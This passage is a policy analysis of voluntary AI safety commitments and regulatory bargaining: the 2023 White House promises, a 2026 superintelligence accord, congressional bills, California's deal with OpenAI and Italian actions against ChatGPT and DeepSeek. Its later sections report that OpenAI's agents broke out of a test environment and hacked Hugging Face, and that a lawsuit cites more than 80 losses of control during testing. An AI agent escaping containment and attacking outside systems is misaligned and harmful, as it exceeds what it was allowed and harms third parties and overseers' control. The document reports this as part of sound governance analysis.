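The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. In 2023 they had some reason to expect such regulations. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already asked Congress to license the most powerful models. But Congress passed no safety law. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the US spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). President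 Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office, though the 2023 promises remained in place.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

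| Joined | Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Apple had five months to publish anything before the scoring ended, while the two earlier groups each had more than 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises better matched what those companies already did.

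The July 2023 group's high scores seem to reflect what kind of company signed early, rather than early signing itself. Six of the seven companies in that group belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, below the average for the September group.

Companies scored highest on commitments that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Fourteen scored 100% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of these did not develop models that produce either. The average score for protecting model weights was about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

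A company that protected its weights well but did not disclose this would also score zero, so these figures understate compliance by an unknown amount. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The study also did not score the companies before they signed, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what they did. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their actions soon after signing.

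### Testing by the government

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in August 2024, when they signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, use their models directly to assess risks. In the scoring study, only these two companies got credit for sharing information with the government. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed further testing agreements in 2026.

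The 2024 agreements became public in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead, so it had a reason to show that federal oversight was working. That may have made an agreement more attractive to OpenAI, but Anthropic also signed one, after saying that the California bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Government testing can also help developers, because officials know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not.

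On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes as partly an attempt to reduce burdensome regulation. The order suggests that developers give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before release. Even this suggestion met notable resistance inside the administration, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

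The day after Trump signed the order, Altman was in Congress promoting proposals that included mandatory review. A developer could have a commercial reason to support this, because it may lose customers if it waits 30 days for a voluntary review that a competitor skips, whereas a mandatory review delays both. Fewer developers may therefore join a voluntary review than would support a mandatory one.

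The order had no penalty for refusing the review, but developers might still have feared one. In the same month, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. A developer could have concluded that showing its models to officials early was safer. No public evidence connects the export controls to a refusal, so this is a guess about what developers believed.

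### The September 2026 accord

Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

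The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can choose its own, and an auditor that wants to keep its client may be reluctant to report problems. The signatories said they would adopt the controls whether or not a law required them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. But the accord's wording would make a breach hard to prove, as the former CFIUS negotiator pointed out.

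Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both the accord and the EU's general-purpose AI code. Meta refused the EU code and xAI accepted only one chapter of it, but both signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the full EU code and the 2023 American commitments, but not the accord. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House meeting.

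The few drawbacks of joining can explain why Meta and xAI signed, but not why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. One possible drawback is legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Whether the legal risk worried Microsoft or Amazon is unknown.

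### The dates announced in December

On 3 December 2026, officials met representatives of the six signatories. SpaceX attended on behalf of xAI, which it owns. The White House then announced a set of dates, according to a Reuters article carried by CNA.

| Step | Date | How the White House described it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Companies agreed |
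| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Companies agreed |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Companies agreed |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Companies committed |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Companies will aim to do so |

The dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone can ask Meta whether it has an auditor and who the auditor is. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good or the minimum standards are strict, because the announcement did not include any requirements for the standards' content.

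The companies accepted these dates without any new penalty for missing them, which counts slightly against the view that only a threat can make an agreement more specific. However, hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little, and the wording is weakest for the one meeting where directors would have to judge whether the company had complied. The midterm elections, which took place between September and December, may also have changed what the companies expected from Congress.

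### Bills in Congress

A few hours before the accord came out, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

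Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked Warner's AI safety bill, Roll Call reported from the Senate in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Warner's office gave the same account to Belmore (2026) for *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the Senate never voted. Cruz's objection shows that the bill could not pass quickly, but not that most senators opposed it.

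Cruz did not oppose all AI legislation. He said Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said he wanted a role for independent judges and an answer to what he called the patchwork of state laws. He was negotiating a different bill with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

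Two weeks earlier, another Republican, Rand Paul, had used the same procedure to stop a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. The bill's sponsor, John Kennedy, is also a Republican (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), so the obstacles to legislation were not simply partisan.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte,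 hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could reach a vote in December.

Any of these bills would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies to regulate themselves and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A government can hardly threaten credibly to legislate when its leaders keep saying they do not want to.

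### When developers want the law

Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight in the weeks before the accord. If they meant it, they may not have seen a federal law as a threat, and a developer that would gain from such a law has no reason to sign an agreement to avoid it.

Federal law could benefit developers by replacing state laws. Obernolte's proposed package would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, and the Senate negotiators were discussing a similar override for certain risks. Suppose state laws cost a developer 30 and a federal law replacing them would cost it 20. The developer would gain 10 if the federal law passed, so making the law more likely would not persuade it to accept a stricter agreement.

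Companies may ask for regulation because they expect not to get it, or because they hope to influence its terms. Their private lobbying on specific clauses would be better evidence of what they want than their general calls for oversight.

The accord may also have made a federal law less likely. After the White House meeting, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews rather than describing the legislation he would like to see. Fleckinger and Glachant's model predicts this effect, because a regulator sees less need for a law once companies have done part of what it would require. Companies would gain even from signing a promise they did not intend to keep, provided legislators took it seriously.

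### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

Some authorities could act without Congress. On 30 September, the day after the accord, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike Warner's proposed board, the FTC already has legal power, because it enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

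But the investigation did not single out companies that refused to sign, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both signatories. It could encourage a company to sign only if the company expected the FTC to treat signatories more leniently, as Innes and Sam found that regulators did in the 33/50 programme. A company might expect this because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the group that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy.

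Signing may also increase a company's legal risk, because it commits the company to promises it could break. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models when none does, the FTC could treat that as deception. The accord's vague wording would make such a case difficult, but the December dates would make it easier.

State laws also apply to developers whether or not they join a federal agreement, so they provide no direct reason to join one. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois requires safety audits. These laws could provide an indirect reason to join if companies hope that a federal agreement will strengthen the argument for overriding state laws.

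Republican leaders have tried several times to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Cruz proposed a federal provision against them, which the Senate removed by a nearly unanimous vote, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). That December Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states over their AI laws. The White House argued that conflicting laws would hold back innovation, Maui Now reported. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but a state that relies on the money may hesitate to pass an AI law. Senator Brian Schatz's office announced a bill to repeal the order.

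Developers therefore face state laws that Congress may override. A company that expects this to happen has less reason to invest in full compliance, while one that expects Congress to fail again may prefer a single federal standard, even a fairly strict one. In June 2026 OpenAI was urging Congress to build on existing state measures, including the Illinois law, which Anthropic also supported. Semafor quotes a person familiar with the industry's thinking who said companies were growing impatient because states were "getting out ahead" of federal action.

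### Legal protection in return for certification

A government without a credible threat can try to make joining more attractive. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, certify AI developers that volunteer. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. California's SB 813, as proposed that year, was similar. The state attorney general would have chosen the certifying organisations, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

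If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it 50 on average, and certification would reduce this to 20, it will spend up to 30 on meeting the certifier's standard. If it expects lawsuits to cost only 5, it will spend no more than 5, even for complete protection. A safe harbour therefore also depends on a threat, but one from courts and injured people rather than from a legislature that has to pass a new law. Courts have decided few cases about harm from general-purpose models, so developers may disagree widely about what protection is worth.

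The main advantage of private certification is that certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature can. But certifiers would compete for customers, and a developer might choose the most lenient one. Ball's answer was to let the government withdraw a careless certifier's licence, though it might notice the carelessness only after an accident. The safe harbour needs no public money, but it could make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to get compensation.

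California's SB 813 became law in 2026 and, according to Crowell & Moring, creates a process to validate AI auditors. This addresses a weakness of the accord, under which companies choose auditors without any common test of their competence. But validating an auditor does not by itself protect the developer that hires it. A developer will pay more for a validated auditor only if customers, insurers or courts take the validation into account. Validation could still make audits more reliable for companies that were going to hire an auditor anyway.

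### Whether developers would leave California

SB 1047 caused the best-known American dispute about relocation. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut down their models and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules and caused serious harm.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities. OpenAI did not say in the letter that it would leave the state itself. Investors and other technology companies also warned that the bill would damage California's position in AI.

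Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it applied to developers doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving to Texas would not have been enough to escape it. He had an interest in saying this. California accounts for about a seventh of the US economy, so leaving that market would cost a leading developer far more than an audit. A company might have challenged the state's power to regulate a model trained elsewhere, but a company that stayed could have brought the same challenge.

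The bill also covered few companies. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to some versions modified at a cost of more than $10 million. A start-up that trained a small model or made minor changes to a large one would not have been covered, but it might still have suffered if large developers had stopped sharing their models freely. That was a more serious argument against the bill than the risk that companies would move their headquarters.

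Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost rather than the risk of their use. The veto therefore cannot show whether he believed the warnings about relocation.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires less of developers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is evidence that leading developers will accept a moderate state law, but weaker evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047.

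Some technology companies do move. In July 2024 Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, citing a California law about gender identity in schools. The following month he supported SB 1047. His position fits the distinction between laws that apply based on where a company has its headquarters and laws that apply based on where it does business.

### Why companies signed

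Fear of legislation explains the 2023 commitments better than it explains the 2026 accord. In 2023 the White House wanted binding rules, although Congress might not have passed them. By September 2026 Trump openly opposed them. Companies could still have been thinking about a later Congress or president, since the accord says its steps might one day become law. Signing would then have given them a chance to write the first draft of that law. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested something similar when he said officials should find out which self-imposed rules the industry could work under and let state legislatures learn from them.

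Public contracts gave companies another reason to please the administration. In May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that wants such work may not want to refuse the president in public. Yet Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, which all sell a great deal to the federal government, had representatives at the September meeting without signing the accord. If contracts had been the main reason to sign, these companies should have been among the first to do so. Palantir mostly builds on other companies' models, so the accord may have seemed less relevant to it, but this does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

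Concern for reputation fits the timing of the accord, which followed reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Investors were also paying attention, since some AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that signs to protect its reputation needs people to notice that it signed, and cares less about terms that nobody can check. The low scores for protecting model weights after 2023 are consistent with this, although companies also have good reasons to keep their security secret.

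Undemanding terms probably influenced companies' decisions to join in every case. The 2023 promises applied only to future models, and many developers had internal safety teams before they signed the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". When an agreement requires almost nothing, a company needs only a small reason to join, so its signature is very weak evidence of which reason it had.

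A developer's motives would be clearer if acting responsibly meant losing ground to a competitor. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a signatory's new model a week before launch. Fixing it might take two months, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. A developer that cared only about appearing responsible would probably delay if the public knew about the fault, but might launch on time if only its board knew.

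## Bargains between one authority and one AI company

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have used their power over charities to negotiate safety terms with OpenAI. Italian regulators have used privacy and consumer law to bargain with OpenAI and with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These authorities already had the power they needed for these negotiations.

### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

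OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, and later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Under that plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. OpenAI was in a hurry because its investor SoftBank could withhold at least $10 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

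Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they were formed elsewhere. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its agreement with OpenAI, cites this power.

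The alternative to a deal was an objection and, if necessary, a lawsuit to stop the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In September 2025 she and Rob Bonta of California told OpenAI's board that the plan was subject to review and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. After the deal, Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by groups critical of the restructuring.

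By then OpenAI had conceded the main point. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which Delaware attributes to prompting from the two attorneys general. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan, and former employees and campaigners also opposed it, so the attorneys general were not the only ones pressing the company.

### Whether OpenAI could have left California

In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. After the deal, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

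Moving would probably not have ended the review, because Delaware's power came from OpenAI's incorporation there and California's covered any charity with assets in the state. OpenAI might have done better by contesting California's power in court. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) set aside arguments about the scope of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied, so it could still have raised them later. But a court case could easily have outlasted SoftBank's deadline.

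Leaving California would have been expensive and might not have freed OpenAI from the rule, so in the one-firm model the option to leave added little to its bargaining power. A departure would still have hurt California, which could have made Bonta more willing to compromise. The memorandum's opening paragraphs refer to thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy.

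### The terms

OpenAI and California signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced similar safety terms the next day.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety decisions | Directors of the new corporation may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The memorandum does not define a safety issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | OpenAI must notify the state before any material change to the committee's authority |
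| Independence | The committee's chair and one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had a year to arrange the second |
| Supervision | Regular meetings with the attorney general's office and a public report every year | The report has to show progress toward the mission, but the memorandum sets no other contents |
| Location | Both headquarters stay in California | The promise is subject to the mission and to the directors' legal duties |

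Neither side can end the memorandum alone, which makes it harder to leave than the EU code. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

The promise to stay does not firmly bind OpenAI. If its directors decided that the mission required a move, they could argue that the memorandum allowed it. The company must give 21 days' written notice before relocating either headquarters, which gives the state time to negotiate or sue, but the state cannot veto the move. OpenAI could also move model training or most of its staff without moving its headquarters.

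Bonta nevertheless listed the promise, next to safety, among the main concessions he had secured in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). If OpenAI never intended to leave, it gave up little by promising to stay. It may then have won easier terms elsewhere in exchange for something it would have done anyway, although the published documents do not show what each side gave up during the talks. Delaware, which also wants companies to stay, did not secure an equivalent promise. Its governor still said he was proud that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home" in the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025).

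The terms added a lot of safety compared with OpenAI's original plan, which gave the nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety, but they mostly preserved arrangements that already existed. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and its approval right is based on practice before the restructuring. The attorneys general therefore did more to stop OpenAI from weakening oversight than to strengthen it.

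Critics doubted that even this would work. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about the safeguards. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. All the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sit on the corporation's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

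### Whether anyone has used the safety terms

The committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's case against OpenAI, that it had formally requested delays twice and caused others by asking for more information. He also said it had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This answers part of Weissman's criticism. But the committee had this power before the agreement, and the public account of his testimony does not give dates for the delays, so they may have had nothing to do with the attorneys general.

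The committee's role before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, is unknown. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. No public evidence shows that anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or that the committee ordered the training pauses that followed the attack.

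The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development as well as release, so these tests fell within its authority. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. A committee that meets occasionally can more easily hold back a finished model than notice a fault in a test already running.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the two states and could confirm compliance with only five, including the promise to stay in California. It presumed compliance with eight more and considered three potentially breached, among them the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The groups behind this assessment opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence.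 Much of what they could not confirm concerns documents OpenAI has not published.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims of misleading the public and creating a nuisance rest on general California laws, not on breach of the memorandum. Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 safety terms.

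One possible reason is that a breach would be hard to prove, because the state would need evidence of directors' reasons to show that they had considered profits in a safety decision. The general laws also offer remedies that the memorandum does not mention. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if it counted each misleading statement or each person affected. For OpenAI, an order restricting how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties in either case.

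The dispute also raises doubts about the memorandum's supervision terms. OpenAI had promised regular meetings and timely information about its operations, yet Bonta had to use subpoenas to investigate. He says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem found at every major AI lab. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

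California had a lot to lose by suing. AI companies based there raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued anyway, which makes his office's future threats more credible. He is elected separately from the governor and does not write the budget, so a fall in tax revenue would hurt him less than the state.

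Leaving California would not protect OpenAI from lawsuits of this kind. At least eight states had already sued it over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta may get another chance to bargain if OpenAI sells shares to the public. A campaign coalition has asked him to revisit the memorandum before any such sale, according to the Economic Security Project. OpenAI would have to give him 21 days' notice if the sale involved a change of control or reduced the nonprofit's special voting rights.

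### ChatGPT's suspension in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models, did not properly explain what it did with the data and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

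The EU's data protection law gave the authority this power. A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the regulator in that country, but OpenAI had no European headquarters, so the Italian authority could act alone. It could also fine OpenAI up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

The order did not mention blocking ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not offer the chatbot to Italians without processing their data. It cut off access within about a day and refunded subscribers. The two sides negotiated after the authority had carried out its threat, so OpenAI did not have to guess whether the authority was bluffing.

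Staying out of Italy would have cost OpenAI almost nothing in the short run. The company later described a €15 million fine as nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. But other European regulators were asking similar questions, and in April they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI would probably have had to make similar changes to remain in much larger markets, so it had little to gain by refusing them in Italy.

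On 11 April the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order.

| What the authority wanted | What OpenAI had done when ChatGPT returned |
| --- | --- |
| Explain how it used personal data, including for training | Published information for users and non-users |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Offered an online form to people across Europe |
| Let people correct or delete false information about themselves | Offered deletion, saying that correction was not technically possible |
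| Ask users' ages, then introduce a proper age check | Asked users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it left. The authority compromised on correction and gave OpenAI until the end of September to introduce the full age check. Waiting until OpenAI had met every demand would have kept Italians without a popular product for months, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had already called the block disproportionate. The authority is independent of the government, so it could continue despite his criticism.

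In December 2024 the authority announced the €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The earlier order had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, so the loss of access looks like the more effective threat. However, OpenAI may also have considered the possibility of a fine when it agreed to the changes.

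By the time of the fine, OpenAI had established a European headquarters in Ireland, which made the Irish regulator its main supervisor for later privacy questions. A company can therefore move away from a particular authority without leaving the market, though the same European law still applies.

### DeepSeek in Italy

In late January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. According to the authority, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

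European data protection law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, so DeepSeek's legal position was weak. It was in a stronger position in practice, because it had no Italian office and the authority would have struggled to collect a fine in China. Italians could still reach the chatbot on the web, and anyone could download DeepSeek's open models and run them without the company's help.

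An authority in this position may need other companies to enforce its decision. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies have large businesses in Europe, so they have more to lose than DeepSeek by ignoring a European regulator. But it was up to them whether to remove the apps, and neither could take down DeepSeek's website.

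DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 the authority began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent information. DeepSeek offered clearer warnings, including in Italian, and said it would work on reducing false answers. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had accepted these commitments and closed the case without finding a breach. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, the authority can reopen the case and fine it up to €10 million.

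DeepSeek may have responded differently because a warning is easy to add, while the privacy order might have required it to change how it collected, stored and used data. It may also have become more interested in the Italian market after January. In either case, its claim that European law did not apply was a poor guide to whether it would negotiate with an Italian authority. The consumer agreement did not settle the privacy dispute.

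### Comparing the cases

| | OpenAI in California and Delaware | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company could lose | At least $10 billion in investment and possibly the restructuring | Little Italian revenue, but possibly access to other European markets | Probably little Italian revenue |
| Reach of the authority's power | OpenAI's corporate structure and charitable assets | OpenAI's use of data from people in Italy | Similar in law, but hard to enforce against a company in China |
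| Authority's cost of acting | Litigation, and possibly jobs and tax revenue in California | Public and political criticism | Probably less criticism, but more difficulty with enforcement |
| Result | OpenAI accepted safety terms and promised to stay | OpenAI withdrew, made changes and returned | DeepSeek rejected the privacy authority's power but made consumer commitments |

OpenAI and DeepSeek both seem to have earned little in Italy, so the value of that market does not explain why they responded so differently to the country's privacy authority. OpenAI planned to expand across Europe and expected to deal with regulators there for years. DeepSeek gave much of its work away and had fewer European assets to protect. An authority's leverage may therefore depend more on a company's plans than on its current sales.

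California potentially had much more to lose by acting than Italy did, but the attorneys general could stop something OpenAI urgently wanted. They could also wait, while OpenAI had a deadline. Their advantage will be hard to repeat with other developers, because few are controlled by a charity.

These cases cannot establish a success rate. They are well known because the authorities acted publicly, so they leave out companies that quietly complied and authorities that decided a threat was not worth making. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of the market's value from that of the law, the product or the company's nationality.

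The Italian cases are a weak guide to catastrophic risk. They dealt mainly with privacy and consumer information, and an official could check many of the agreed changes by opening the chatbot. Withdrawal from Italy also protected people there from much of what worried the privacy authority, but it would not protect them from an agent that escaped during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, broke out of OpenAI's own systems. An authority worried about such an escape needs power over how the company develops its models, even if the company offers no product in its territory.
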